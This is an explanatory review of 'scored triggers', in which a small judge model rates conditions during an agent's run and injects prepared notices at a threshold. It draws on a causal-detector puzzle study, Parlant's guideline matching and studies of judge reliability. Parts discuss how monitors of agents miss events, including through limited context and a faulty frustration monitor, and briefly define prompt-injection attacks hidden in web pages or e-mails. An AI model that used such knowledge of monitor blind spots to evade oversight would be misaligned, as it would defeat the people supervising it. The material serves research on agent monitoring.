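# Using a small language model to decide when to prompt a running agent: reliability, thresholds and bias

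## What a scored trigger is and where the idea came from

A scored trigger sends a prepared message to an AI agent when the message becomes relevant. An agent is a language model that works on a task over many steps, acting, reading the result and acting again. A second language model, called the judge, follows the run and is usually smaller and cheaper. At each check, the judge receives a plain-language description of a situation (the condition) and some of the agent's recent steps, and it rates how strongly the condition holds, often from 0 to 10. If the rating reaches a fixed level (the score threshold), the system adds the message to the agent's context, which is the text the agent reads before its next step. The added message is called an injection, and the whole event is called a firing.

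*Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (Alderete, Benthall and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system, built around a puzzle from developmental psychology. The agent has five objects and a detector that lights up when the right ones are placed on it, and it must work out which objects matter and what the rule is. Suppose it finds that A and B light the detector together but not singly, and confirms this several times. The rule then changes without warning. The agent puts A and B back on the detector, nothing happens, and it tries them again. A small model reads the latest messages and rates the condition "a rule that used to work has stopped working" at 7. Because the threshold is 6, the system adds the notice "The causal rule appears to have changed" to the agent's context, and the agent starts testing the objects afresh. The puzzle, threshold and notice are real, but the score of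 7 is made up for illustration.

### Five parts that can fail separately

A scored trigger has five parts: the condition, the material shown to the judge, the score, the threshold and the injected message. A fault in any one of them can spoil the result.

A condition can describe the wrong situation. "The agent is repeating itself" fits an agent that is stuck, but it also fits one that correctly reruns the same test after every edit. The material can leave out what the judge needs. If the excerpt starts after the agent's last success, nothing in it shows that the rule ever worked. The score can change between readings of the same text, which is called the judge's run-to-run variance. A model that samples its answers may give a 7 on one reading and a 5 on the next. The threshold can also be too high. At a setting of 8, the run above would have continued without any notice.

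The message can also arrive on time without helping the agent. In another version of the puzzle, the right objects lit the detector only 70% of the time. Alderete and colleagues had a trigger for this situation, and it fired in 77% of those runs, but the same model solved 22 of 30 puzzles with triggers and 23 of 30 without them. The researchers' explanation is that the agent learned its evidence was unreliable but had no method for weighing it. Detection and benefit therefore need separate measures. Benefit can be measured by the recovery rate, which is the share of failing runs that interventions rescue, and the disruption rate, which is the share of succeeding runs that they spoil.

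### Two neighbouring ideas

Security researchers use "prompt injection" to mean an attack in which an outsider hides instructions in something the agent will read, such as a web page or an e-mail, hoping the agent will follow them instead of its operator's. A scored trigger's injection, by contrast, is text that the system's own designers wrote in advance. Both work because any text in the context can steer what the model does next.

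The same model can judge a run in progress or grade finished work, but the two tasks differ. *When LLMs Forget What They Believe* (Zhu and Yuan, 2026) used a language model to mark completed answers as keeping or breaking a rule, and *3D GameDev Arena* (Bai, Jian and colleagues, 2026) used one to review the logs of coding agents after they had finished. A grader like these can see what came later and its mistakes distort the reported results, whereas the model in a scored trigger sees only what has happened so far and its mistakes change the run itself. Judging during the run is harder, but it can catch a deviation earlier. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that a check at completion may find a deviation only after the agent has put a great deal of work into it. Good performance as a grader is therefore only indirect evidence that a model will do well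 in a trigger.

### Why designers add messages during a run

The simplest alternative is to put every instruction at the start, but designers report that agents follow such instructions less reliably as the run gets longer. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026), a design report on a coding agent named OpenDev, gives the example of an agent whose opening instructions require it to run the tests after each edit. It does so at first, but after 20 tool calls (actions such as reading a file or running a command) it silently stops, though the instruction is still in its context. The report describes such lapses as consistent in sessions of more than 15 tool calls but gives no controlled measurements.

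Controlled experiments find that models follow instructions less reliably as a conversation goes on, but the decline varies by model and by rule. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (Gamage, 2026) ran models through a scripted debugging session under eight formatting rules and checked the output by text matching, without a judge. Mistral Large 3 obeyed a ban on bullet points in 73% of trials at turn 5 but only 20% at turn 25, while always including a required incident number over the same turns. Gemma 4 31B broke no rules in the same condition. Gamage acknowledges that some of the measured decline may come from models imitating their own earlier replies once those contain bullet points.

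McMillan (2026), in *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, studied 1,650 sessions of the coding agent Claude Code, most of them under an instruction to begin every function with a fixed comment. In the main group of sessions, the odds that the agent complied fell by about 5.6% with each additional function it wrote. McMillan noticed this pattern during the analysis and had not set out to test it. Of the three tasks long enough to show a trend, one had a steep decline, one a mild decline and one no steady decline.

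The case for prompting a running agent is weaker for the newest models, at least if the worry is that they forget their instructions. In their main experiment, Zhu and Yuan tested seven models in conversations of up to 12 turns. On average, the models completed the request and kept the standing rule 90.9% of the time at turn 3 and 90.0% at turn 12, though individual models' overall rates ranged from 62.4% to 100%. In 88.6% of the failures, the model could still state the rule when asked but did not apply it. Bai and colleagues studied much longer runs, in which agents built 3D browser games from an empty folder over roughly a thousand model calls. For GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and Kimi K3, between 96% and 100% of the sampled operations still served the task. The few real violations broke instructions about how to work, such as starting to code when told only to plan.

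So a trigger that only reminds a strong agent of its goal is probably of little use. Triggers are better used for rules about method, which strong agents still sometimes break, and for situations that the opening instructions don't cover. The detector puzzle is one such situation. The agent had not forgotten its instructions, but they never mentioned that the rule might change. Alderete and colleagues prefer to start with a small set of instructions and add to it when the evidence calls for it, rather than describe every such possibility in advance.

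There is some evidence that a well-placed reminder helps a model follow an instruction. In *Did You Forget What I Asked?*, Mittal (2026) gave three models a formatting rule together with an unrelated task. Compliance was mostly between 67% and 88% when the rule sat inside ordinary prose, and between 90% and 100% when it had a prominent heading and a reminder in the last line. The experiment used single prompts rather than agent runs, and it changed the heading and the reminder together, so their effects cannot be separated. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions was also 6 to 10 points lower with the formatting rule than without one.

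The OpenDev report argues against constant reminders because a reminder at every step becomes noise, and it describes early versions in which the agent began to loop on the reminder itself. Sending reminders only when they apply, rather than on a fixed schedule, requires a way to detect when that is. OpenDev uses ordinary code for this, which works well for counting failed commands or consecutive file reads. Writing code that recognises when a theory has stopped fitting the evidence is much harder, but a language model can attempt this from a one-sentence description.

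A small model is also cheap enough to run at every step. Alderete and colleagues ran their agent on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and their judge on the lighter Claude Haiku 4.5, which received a short excerpt and a summary of the run, whereas agents reread their history at every action. In the game-building runs of Bai and colleagues, the models read 39 to 49 times as much stored text as new text. Checking triggers can still add substantially to the cost of a run. With four triggers to check, the full agent in the detector puzzle cost 30% to 50% more than the plain one under the same step limit, and the judge's calls accounted for most of the difference.

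### Terms for right and wrong firings

Suppose a judge makes 100 checks, and a careful person later decides whether the condition really held each time. The numbers below are invented to show how the terms work.

| | Condition holds | Condition does not hold | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger fires | 8 | 12 (false alarms) | 20 |
| Trigger stays silent | 2 (misses) | 78 | 80 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

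A false alarm is a firing when the condition does not hold, and a miss is a check at which the condition holds but the trigger does not fire. Sensitivity is how often the trigger fires when the condition holds, here 8 of 10 checks, or 80%. Precision, which some papers call positive predictive value, is the share of firings in which the condition holds, here 8 of 20, or 40%. Precision can be this much lower than sensitivity because the condition is rare. The trigger was correctly silent in 78 of the 90 checks where the condition did not hold, but the other 12 produced more false alarms than there were correct firings.

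Researchers do not all calculate sensitivity in the same way. Alderete and colleagues report a sensitivity of 100% for their rule-change trigger, but they count only runs in which the agent went on to find the new rule. They exclude runs in which the rule changed, the trigger did not fire and the agent failed, though such runs could well contain misses by the definition above.

Calibration is the match between a score and how often the condition holds at that score. Suppose ten of the 20 firings in the table had a score of 7, and the condition held in three of those ten. A 7 from this judge then corresponds to a 30% chance, and anyone who reads it as 70% will trust it too much. A designer who has measured these frequencies can still choose a sensible threshold for a poorly calibrated judge, as long as the condition holds more often at higher scores.

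### An early form: reflection in Generative Agents

Agents have used a model's ratings to trigger events since at least 2023. *Generative Agents* (Park et al., 2023) describes a simulated small town of 25 characters, all run by a version of ChatGPT. Whenever a character formed a new memory, the model rated its likely poignancy from 1 (purely mundane) to 10 (something like a break-up). Cleaning up the room received a 2, and asking a crush out on a date received an 8. When the ratings of recent events added up to more than 150, the character paused to reflect. The model then read the 100 latest memories, proposed three questions about them, and drew general conclusions, which the system stored in memory with the ordinary observations. Characters reflected two or three times per simulated day.

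This design had a language model's numerical rating, a fixed level and an automatic consequence, but it differed from a scored trigger in other ways. The model that played the characters also rated their memories, so there was no separate judge. It rated the importance of single events, not whether the run had reached a described situation. Passing the level triggered the character's own reflection rather than a message written beforehand. One odd rating also hardly mattered, because the ratings were added up and it took 19 events rated 8, or 76 rated 2, to pass 150. In the detector puzzle, a single score decides whether the trigger fires.

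The evidence does not establish that later triggers came from the reflection mechanism. *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (2026), a retrospective on agent memory systems, treats the importance rating mainly as one of three factors for choosing which memories to retrieve. It describes the lasting contribution as the principle that an agent manages its own memory. Alderete and colleagues trace their triggers to runtime verification, which checks a program against a specification while it runs, and do not cite *Generative Agents*.

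A closer example comes from customer service. *Attentive Reasoning Queries* (Karov, Zohar and Marcovitz, 2025) describes Parlant, a framework in which a business writes guidelines of the form "when X, then Y". Before each reply, a language model scores from 1 to 10 how strongly each guideline applies at that point in the conversation, and Parlant uses those scoring 6 or more to help shape the reply. The paper's reasons for this design are that, over long conversations, models drift from their guidelines and lose track of earlier context.

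## Two systems that fire at a score of 6

The detector puzzle and Parlant both act on a score of 6 or more, and neither team published a comparison with another threshold. The detector puzzle provides better evidence of how a scored trigger affects a run, because Alderete and colleagues ran the same agent with and without triggers and counted how many runs ended each way.

### A puzzle whose rule changes partway

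Psychologists devised the original detector to study how young children learn about causes. In the version for AI agents, the opening instructions describe two possible rules: the detector lights up only when all the active objects are on it, or it lights up when any one of them is. The agent places or removes one object at a time, sees whether the detector lights up, and may submit its answer at any point within 75 actions. A correct answer names the rule and the exact set of active objects.

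In the main version, the detector at first needs A and B together to light. The rule changes after the agent has lit it a set number of times. In the easier runs, C alone then lights the detector, while the harder runs require C, D and E together, one of ten possible triples.

A quirk in this version's scoring affects all the results. The answer "A and B" is always scored as right before the change and as wrong just after it, even if the agent had no chance to find out about the change. Alderete and colleagues discovered the quirk partway through their experiments, and from then on they sorted runs by how often the detector had lit up. If the rule changes after the detector has lit up three times, a run with fewer than three ended before the change, a run with exactly three counts as a premature answer, and in a run with four or more the agent saw evidence of the new rule.

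The researchers compared three agents, all running on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The plain agent had only the task description. The graph-only agent also had a map of four phases (test single objects, test combinations, review the evidence, verify), with an objective and advice for each, and it announced when it was moving between phases. The full system had the map and four scored triggers, with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the judge. Both models ran at temperature 1.0, so the same input could produce different answers.

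### From excerpt to notice

Ordinary code first checks that the run has lasted long enough and that the trigger has not fired before. Each trigger has its own minimum number of steps and its own condition, and adds a new phase to the agent's map when it fires.

| Trigger | Minimum steps | Condition, abridged | Purpose of the added phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stagnation | 6, and only if the detector has never lit up | The agent is stuck in an ineffective pattern | Consider other kinds of rule |
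| Order | 8 | The sequence of placement could explain surprising results | Vary the order of the same objects |
| Randomness | 8 | The same arrangement has given different results | Repeat an arrangement and estimate how often it works |
| Rule change | 10 | A rule that worked for several trials has stopped working | Retest the objects under the new rule |

If the code lets a trigger through, the system sends the judge the last five messages, each cut to 300 characters, along with the agent's current phase and a summary of its exploration. Five messages cover only two or three actions and their results, so the judge depends on the summary for the earlier successes that the rule-change condition mentions. The agent writes its reasoning first and its action last, so if the system keeps only the beginning of a long message, the cut removes the action.

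The prompt states one condition and asks the judge to rate how strongly the agent's situation meets it. Zero means "definitely not met" and 10 means "clearly met", but the prompt doesn't describe the numbers in between. The judge must reply with the number alone, so it cannot work through the evidence in writing first. All four triggers have a threshold of 6.0.

Several conditions can hold at the same time. After the rule changes, the agent may place A and B on the detector, as it did before, and see nothing happen. This fits the rule-change condition, but it also fits the randomness condition, because the same arrangement has now given different results, and the order condition describes much the same sign. The system therefore lets only the highest-scoring condition fire, plus at most one runner-up within a point of it. For example, if rule change and randomness both scored 8 and order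 scored 6, the first two would fire and the agent would receive two different explanations of the same event. The rule applies to each check separately, and the published description mentions nothing that would stop a condition outscored at one check from firing at a later one.

When a trigger fires, the agent receives a short notice that a new phase is available. For a rule change, the phase comes with advice to count the earlier successes, retest every object on its own, retest combinations, and consider whether the rule changes back and forth or has changed permanently.

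Alderete and colleagues let each trigger fire only once per run to isolate the effect of a single notice, although the production version of their software allows repeated firings. This limit makes an early false alarm more harmful, because the trigger can't fire again when the real event happens. In a run that uses all 75 actions, the judge could rate the rule-change condition more than 60 times, and any one of those ratings can set off the trigger.

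### Fewer premature answers, but little change in reasoning

The clearest results come from the harder puzzle, with 50 runs per agent.

| | Plain agent | Graph-only agent | Full system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in which the rule changed | 37 | 47 | 46 |
| Premature answers | 7 (14%) | 14 (28%) | 3 (6%) |
| Runs that saw new evidence | 30 | 33 | 43 |
| Correct among those | 22 (73.3%) | 31 (93.9%) | 41 (95.3%) |
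| Correct overall | 35 (70%) | 34 (68%) | 45 (90%) |

Adding triggers to the map cut premature answers from 28% of runs to 6% (p = 0.003). Once an agent had seen new evidence, the triggers barely changed its accuracy (93.9% without them, 95.3% with them), so the map accounts for nearly all the improvement on that measure. In all eight of its errors after seeing new evidence, the plain agent named all five objects. Alderete and colleagues take this to mean that it had noticed the change but could not find the right triple. No agent that had seen new evidence went back to answering "A and B".

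The triggers look less useful when the full system is compared with the plain agent. The plain agent's rate of premature answers was 14%, against 6% for the full system, and the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.159). The map had made premature answers more common, because an agent that explores systematically reaches the change more often and can then stop too soon. This was clearer on the easier puzzle, where each agent had 110 runs and premature answers made up 11% of runs for the plain agent, 22% for the graph-only agent and 9% for the full system. The full system solved the puzzle in 98 runs, the plain agent in 96 and the graph-only agent in 85. There, the triggers mostly corrected a problem the map had caused. The full system beat the plain agent in the first of three batches and lost narrowly in the other two.

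In the harder puzzle, the full system's lead over the plain agent was much larger, at 90% to 70%. The map helped the agent find the triple, and the triggers helped it continue long enough to look. When the researchers cut the limit from 75 actions to 50, the full system solved 18 of 25 puzzles and the plain agent 17. They attribute the smaller lead to the rule-change trigger having less time to fire before the agent answered.

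Alderete and colleagues did not test an agent with triggers but no map, because their triggers work by adding phases to a map. Their figures therefore can't be used to estimate how much a scored trigger would help an ordinary agent. The researchers also did not test an agent that received the same notice at a fixed or random step, so it is possible that the notice and its advice would have helped at almost any time and that the judge's choice of moment added little.

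### What the 100% sensitivity counts

Alderete and colleagues report a precision of 97.1% for their rule-change trigger, in addition to the 100% sensitivity, which counts only runs in which the agent went on to solve the puzzle. Their table of firings allows a fuller count, but it covers only the easier puzzle and an early pilot with three objects, not the harder puzzle, where the triggers helped most.

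| Runs of the full system | Rule changed | Fired, then solved | Fired, then failed | Never fired (all failed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-object pilot | 24 | 19 | 1 | 4 |
| First batch | 30 | 28 | 0 | 2 |
| Second batch | 27 | 23 | 0 | 4 |
| Third batch, change after 3 successes | 49 | 43 | 1 | 5 |
| Third batch, change after 5 successes | 27 | 19 | 2 | 6 |
| Total | 157 | 132 | 4 | 21 |

The trigger fired in 136 of the 157 runs, or 87%. The agent failed in all 21 other runs, and the published sensitivity excludes them.

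Some of the 21 may not be misses. Most ended in premature answers, so the judge may have had nothing to detect. It might be fairer to count only runs in which the agent saw new evidence. The five-object batches had 115 of these, and the trigger fired in 113 or 114 of them, which gives a sensitivity of 98% or 99% with at least one probable miss. But this count favours the trigger, because it includes a run only if the agent kept exploring after the change, which is what the notice prompts it to do. If the judge overlooked a change and the agent then gave up, the run would be left out. The trigger could therefore have caught well below 98% of detectable changes.

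The precision figure has a similar weakness, because it is based on taking the agent's success as proof that the trigger was right. A correct detection counts as a false positive if the agent then searches poorly, and a false alarm counts as a true positive if the agent solves the puzzle anyway. If the runs ended as they did, a trigger that fired in all 157 of them, whatever the agent had seen, would have a sensitivity of 100% and a precision of 84% by the same method. Figures like these depend heavily on how good the agent is at the puzzle. On the easier rule, the plain agent had no triggers and still solved 79 of the 81 runs in which it saw new evidence. This also counts against the researchers' description of a firing as necessary for adapting to the new rule.

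Measuring false alarms requires runs in which the rule never changed. Alderete and colleagues mention in a footnote that the trigger correctly does not fire in runs that end before the change, but they give no count. The version in which the right objects work only 70% of the time would be a harder test, because a pair can light the detector several times in a row and then fail, which looks much like a rule change. The paper does not report how often the rule-change trigger fired in those runs.

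The timing of the firings also matters, because the researchers' account of the benefit is puzzling. They describe a premature answer as one the agent submits before it has seen any evidence of the change. But the rule-change trigger can fire correctly only after that evidence has appeared, so a correct firing could not prevent such an answer.

One possible explanation is that the premature category is broader than its description. The researchers sorted runs by the number of successes, so an agent that tried A and B again, saw the detector stay dark and still answered "A and B" would also count as premature. A correct notice could make such a run succeed. Another possibility is that some notices were false alarms that came before the change and kept the agent exploring until the evidence appeared. The four firings in failed runs don't distinguish between these explanations. Alderete and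 colleagues count all four as correct detections, but two were in runs classed as premature, where by the researchers' description there was nothing yet to detect. Their logs record the step and score of each firing, so a table of firing times could show which explanation is right.

### Runs in which the triggers did not help or did harm

When the rule changed after five successes instead of three, the plain agent solved all 50 of its puzzles, the graph-only agent 45 and the full system 42. Part of the gap comes from the scoring, which counts any run that ends before the change as correct. The plain agent reached the change in only three runs, while the full system reached it in 27. The full system solved all 19 of those in which it saw new evidence and answered too early in the other eight. It therefore lost points by exploring for longer, which might be a strength in a task with fairer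 scoring.

The triggers probably caused the longer exploration, since the graph-only agent had the same map and reached the change in only nine runs. Early false alarms from the rule-change trigger would have this effect, as would notices from the order or randomness triggers. The experiment does not isolate the cause.

In another version of the puzzle, the detector lights up if the agent places A and then B, but not if it places B first. With four objects and 100 actions, the full system solved 30% of these puzzles and the plain agent 20%, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.276). With 125 actions, the plain agent did better, though Alderete and colleagues publish no figures for this result. They attribute it to the triggers making the agent settle on an answer too early. If they are right, the kind of notice that keeps an agent working in one task can make it stop too soon in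 another.

The randomness trigger is the clearest case of detection that didn't help. It fired in most of the runs with a 70% detector but did not raise the number of puzzles solved. Its notice opened a phase for repeating an arrangement and estimating how often it worked, which seems sensible. The researchers later revised the map four times and adjusted the triggers, but still found no reliable gain on the random or the order-dependent version.

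After the three-object pilot, Alderete and colleagues saw signs that a threshold of 7 or more could reduce false alarms. They kept 6 for all four triggers because tuning each condition separately would have made the results harder to interpret. That was reasonable for an experiment, but it gives other designers no reason to prefer 6. The recorded scores could show which firings a threshold of 7 would have blocked or delayed, but not how the agent would have behaved as a result.

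The full system cost 30% to 50% more, but this was a small sum in this experiment, where 1,085 runs across all the agents cost about $807 in total. IBM's Watson Orchestrate agent platform has a feature that matches written guidelines to the conversation before every user message and every tool result. IBM estimates that it adds about 40% more model calls and between half a second and three seconds per turn. The customer has to wait for that check, so in a live conversation the delay may matter more than the price.

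### Parlant's score for each guideline

In Parlant, the score selects guidelines for a customer-service agent's next reply. In the tests by Karov and colleagues, the same version of GPT-4o served as the judge and wrote the replies, so the results don't show how well a small model monitors a larger one. The judge was also given much more information than the one in the detector puzzle: the whole conversation, recent tool results, a description of the agent's role and a glossary of the business's terms. It ran at a temperature of 0.15, which allows less variation between readings than 1.0.

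Once a guideline is active, Parlant passes its score to the model that writes the reply, which uses it to choose between conflicting guidelines. Parlant's scale starts at 1 and rates whether the guideline should be active, not just whether its condition holds, so a 6 in Parlant is not quite the same as a 6 in the detector puzzle.

The difference matters for instructions the agent has already carried out. Karov and colleagues give the example of two guidelines for a customer ordering a pizza. One is to offer a two-for-one deal, and the other is never to recommend pineapple. Their conditions are identical, but the agent should make the offer once and avoid pineapple for the whole order. A judge that rated only the condition would give both guidelines the same score on every turn, so the agent would keep repeating the offer.

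Parlant therefore has the model decide, for each guideline, whether the condition applies now and whether the action is one-time or continuing. A continuing action stays active as long as the condition holds. For a one-time action, the model checks whether the agent has already performed it and, if so, whether the condition has since lapsed and come true again. For example, an instruction about answering questions applies again to each new question. If the agent has done only part of a one-time action, Parlant instructs the model to treat the whole action as done.

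If the agent has followed a guideline before, the model must give it a score of 6 and also answer yes to a separate question about whether it should apply again. The detector puzzle never sends the same notice twice, so it doesn't need this question, but that approach would not work for a condition that can recur many times in a run, such as a failed test.

The model answers in a fixed form. It copies out the condition, explains whether the condition holds, works through the questions about earlier application, and then gives the score. Karov and colleagues call this method Attentive Reasoning Queries (ARQ). They compared it with free written reasoning and with no written reasoning on 22 tests of guideline selection, running each test five times.

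| Reasoning before the decision | Tests passed | Average length of output |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.4% | 48 tokens |
| Free reasoning | 80.9% | 405 tokens |
| Fixed form (ARQ) | 84.2% | 289 tokens |

The model passed a test only if it selected exactly the right guidelines. The form passed about four more of the 110 test runs than free reasoning did, which is too few to rank the two methods. Its lead of almost 14 points over no reasoning is more convincing, but it rests on only 22 situations. In the wider set of 87 tests, which also covered tool use and replies, the tests that only the form passed mainly involved reapplying guidelines or avoiding invented facts. Karov and colleagues acknowledge that their method still needs testing on scenarios they did not use to develop it.

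These results suggest that the judge in the detector puzzle might do better if it could reason before giving its number. But they come from a larger model and a different task. The form also required about six times as much output as a bare answer, which is a lot for a judge that runs at every step.

The tests do not show whether 6 was a good threshold, because they measure only the final selection of guidelines at that setting. Karov and colleagues used a lower threshold for tools in the same system. The model works out the details of a call for any tool that scores 5 or more, and a separate yes-or-no answer determines whether the call goes ahead.

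### From scores to yes-or-no answers

Parlant's developers have since rebuilt this part of the system. According to the release notes, version 2.0.0 renamed the component the guideline matcher and added a choice of matching strategies. By mid-2026, Parlant's documentation page *Guideline Matching* described separate prompts for different kinds of guideline. In its examples, the model explains its reasoning and then gives a yes or no, rather than a number, for whether the guideline applies. If the agent has already followed a guideline, the model also says whether the condition has come true again, whether the agent failed to take the action, and whether the guideline should apply again. The page's outline of the process still includes a score from 0 to 10 but gives no threshold, so it is unclear whether the score is still used to decide anything.

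Parlant's developers use separate prompts because guidelines need different amounts of thought. The model can tell whether a customer is asking about opening hours from the latest message alone, but it must look back through the conversation to tell whether the agent has already explained the returns policy. One call per guideline would be too slow for a business with a hundred of them, and a single call for all of them would be less accurate, so the system evaluates similar guidelines together in batches. Parlant publishes no measurements of how batching affects accuracy. The judge in the detector puzzle had a simpler job, with four conditions and a separate prompt for each.

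Designers can now also settle conflicts between guidelines in advance, which Karov and colleagues had left partly to the score. They can declare that one guideline suppresses another or takes priority over it, and Parlant's *Conversation Engineering* blog lists numeric priorities among the additions in version 3.3, released in March 2026. Version 3.1 added support for matchers written in ordinary code, according to Parlant's release notes, so some conditions can be checked without a model's judgment.

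The preview of version 4 still includes match scores. In a sample log, a guideline about asking for an order number scores 0.94 and one about polite acknowledgement scores 0.71, with no explanation of how the system calculates the scores. Parlant also reports that its new engine raised the pass rate of Gemini 3.5 Flash from 83% to 89% on the airline tasks of τ²-bench, a test for customer-service agents. Parlant compared the model alone with the model using the paid version of the engine, which also reviews the agent's actions before they reach the customer, so it is unknown how much of the gain comes from matching guidelines.

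## Whether a small judge can recognise the moment to intervene

A judge can give a wrong score because it misreads the evidence or because it was never given the evidence it needed. A stronger model may misread less often, but it can't make up for missing evidence.

### Evidence outside the excerpt

Suppose a trigger in the detector puzzle shows the judge only the last five messages. In run X, objects A and B lit the detector three times early on. The rule then changed, the agent spent a while on other objects, and it has just put A and B back, with no effect. In run Y, the agent has just put A and B together for the first time, also with no effect. The condition "a rule that used to work has stopped working" holds only in X, but the last five messages are word for word the same in both runs.

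No threshold can separate these runs. If the judge gives both a 5, a threshold of 5 fires in both and a threshold of 6 fires in neither. Random variation in the scores doesn't help, because if the judge gives this text a 6 or more on 30% of readings, a threshold of 6 fires 30% of the time in both runs like X and runs like Y, and moving the threshold changes both rates equally. Only more input can help, such as a longer excerpt or a summary that records the early successes.

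*trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) tested the same point on a simulated customer-support desk. A script produced correct runs, and a program then inserted a single fault into copies of them, such as a refund without the required eligibility check. The judges gave yes/no verdicts on finished runs. In 200 of the 300 faulty runs, the final reply to the customer was identical to the one in the correct run. A model with 14 billion parameters that read only the request and the reply flagged between 34% and 76% of these faults, depending on the type, but it flagged the matching correct runs just as often, so it had detected nothing. When the same model received every step and an instruction to check each one, it flagged all 200 faults and none of the 100 correct runs.

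Even with the same complete set of steps and the same instruction, a smaller, 8-billion-parameter judge flagged 397 of the 400 runs, including every correct one. Mohammadi tried only one model of that size with one prompt, so either could have caused the failure. The larger judge missed 41 of the 50 runs in which the reply contained an invented promise, such as a claim to have cancelled a subscription that appeared in none of the steps. The instruction also mattered. When the larger judge saw every step but was told to assess only the reply, it caught every improper refund but only 6 of 50 wrong tool calls.

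A designer can apply Mohammadi's method by giving the judge pairs of excerpts that differ only in whether the event occurred. If the judge scores both excerpts in a pair the same, it is not detecting the event, no matter how often it triggers a prompt.

Sending the judge the whole run can remedy missing evidence, but it uses many tokens when the judge checks every step. *MCAIR* (2026) reports that a GPT-4o-mini judge used about 1,160 tokens per run when it read only the final answer and 4,960 when it read everything. That judge read each run once, whereas a trigger has to reread the run as it grows. If all steps are equally long, checking every step of a 56-step run means reading 1,596 steps' worth of text with the full history, against 218 with a window of four steps. Another remedy is to let the judge look up evidence itself. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey of such designs, contrasts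 them with passive judges, which must give a verdict on a fixed input even if the decisive evidence is missing.

### A coding run judged action by action

*The Saturation Trap and the Subjectivity of Intervention Timing* (Modgil, 2026) contains the closest test of a small judge's timing. The test used a run in which a Claude agent worked on a bug in astropy, an astronomy library. The run took 56 actions, and the agent struggled in the middle but eventually fixed the bug.

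At each action, the judge answered three yes/no questions from a rubric written for human annotators. Should the agent pause, for example because it is about to repeat a failing strategy? Should it reflect, because it keeps rerunning tests without changing its approach? Should it clarify something, because it is confused but carrying on as if certain? Under the rubric, intervention should be the exception. The judge received either the agent's three previous thoughts (short context) or the whole run so far (full context). The table gives the share of the 56 actions on which each judge answered yes.

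| Judge | Context | Pause | Reflect | Clarify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.4-mini | Short | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| gpt-5.4-mini | Full | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| gpt-5.4 | Short | 0% | 3.6% | 3.6% |
| gpt-5.4 | Full | 14.3% | 32.1% | 23.2% |
| Claude | Short | 12.5% | 23.2% | 21.4% |
| Claude | Full | 7.1% | 32.1% | 14.3% |

The small judge answered no all 336 times, so missing context was not its only problem. gpt-5.4 fired often with the full history but almost never without it. Claude fired on up to 23.2% of actions even with the short window, which contradicts Modgil's conclusion that the larger judges fire only with full context.

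Judges that fired often did not necessarily fire at the right moments. Modgil compared the firings with one annotator's labels, using F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines precision and sensitivity. The highest F1 in the final results was 0.22, and in 12 of the 18 combinations of judge, context and question, the judge matched none of the labels. With full context, gpt-5.4 answered yes to "reflect" on 18 actions, and its F1 implies that only one of them was among the five the annotator had labelled. Eighteen actions picked at random would match 1.6 of the five on average.

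The results were also unstable. Claude with short context answered yes to "reflect" 6 times in an early sweep and 13 times when Modgil repeated the sweep. Its F1 fell from 0.55 to 0.22. Modgil calls the two configurations identical, although the early sweep ran inside an existing session and the repeat used fresh, isolated agents.

The larger model's improvement cost about 90 times the baseline, according to Modgil. The baseline is the small judge with short context, so the figure reflects both a more expensive model and a longer input. Over both contexts, gpt-5.4 cost $13.87 and gpt-5.4-mini cost $1.19, a ratio of about 12.

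The small judge never answered yes, but this doesn't prove that small models can't recognise when to intervene. A yes/no answer doesn't show how close the judge came to yes. If gpt-5.4-mini had rated the same questions from 0 to 10, its scores might have risen from 1 to 4 at the difficult actions, and a low threshold could have detected that rise. The agent also finished the task without help, so it is not obvious that the judge should have intervened.

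### Three annotators who chose different moments

Modgil had three people label the run separately with the same rubric. They flagged 8, 6 and 15 actions. No action appeared on all three lists, and only six appeared on two.

Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Compared in pairs, the annotators disagreed on 27.38% of actions, and chance would have produced 28.74%. Alpha is one minus the ratio of observed to chance disagreement, so here it was 1 − 27.38/28.74, or 0.047. The usual minimum for even tentative conclusions is 0.667.

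The annotators also disagreed about which kind of help the agent needed. One never chose "pause" and marked 13 of 15 flagged actions "clarify", a label that the other two used only twice each. Agreement was weak on "reflect" (+0.226) and below chance on "clarify" (−0.106). One annotator initially marked 53 of the 56 actions "clarify", and Modgil discarded those labels, explained the task again and asked for new ones.

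Treating one annotator as the judge and another as the truth shows how much this affects an accuracy figure. The annotators who flagged 8 and 6 actions had three in common. Measured against the labels of the one who flagged 8, the other has a precision of 50%, a sensitivity of 38% and an F1 of 0.43. The annotators who flagged 6 and 15 actions had none in common, which gives an F1 of 0. A judge that copied the six-action annotator perfectly would therefore have an F1 of 1, 0.43 or 0, depending on whose labels the researcher used. These figures count any kind of intervention as a match, so they are not directly comparable with the judges' scores on single questions. But they show that a low score may reflect the labels as much as the judge, and a high score may only mean that the judge shares one annotator's habits.

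One run and three annotators can't establish how much people disagree in general, and other studies found more agreement. In *DelegationBench* (2026), three annotators read 156 scenarios and decided whether an agent should act or hold back. Their alpha was 0.543 for that choice and 0.437 when they also had to say what the agent should do instead. *Human Interventions as Labels* (2026) compared an annotator with an overseer that followed fixed rules on 60 episodes. Their kappa, a similar measure for two raters, was 0.900 for when to intervene. People can evidently agree on when to intervene if the criterion is explicit enough.

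Version 2 of Modgil's paper corrects another finding, that agents show no sign of recovery once they are in difficulty. This came from a separate monitor that kept a running score of the agent's simulated "frustration" and fired at 0.7. In five runs the score passed 0.7 and stayed there, and the monitor's triggers fired on between 39% and 83% of all actions. Modgil first attributed this to the agents, but in the erratum he attributes it to the monitor. None of the monitor's eight rules could lower the score, and a fault in the replay code stopped the score from fading over time, so the monitor could not have registered a recovery. A simple word search found recovery-like language in 21 of the 218 steps. The judge sweep and the annotator study did not depend on this monitor, so the error does not affect their results.

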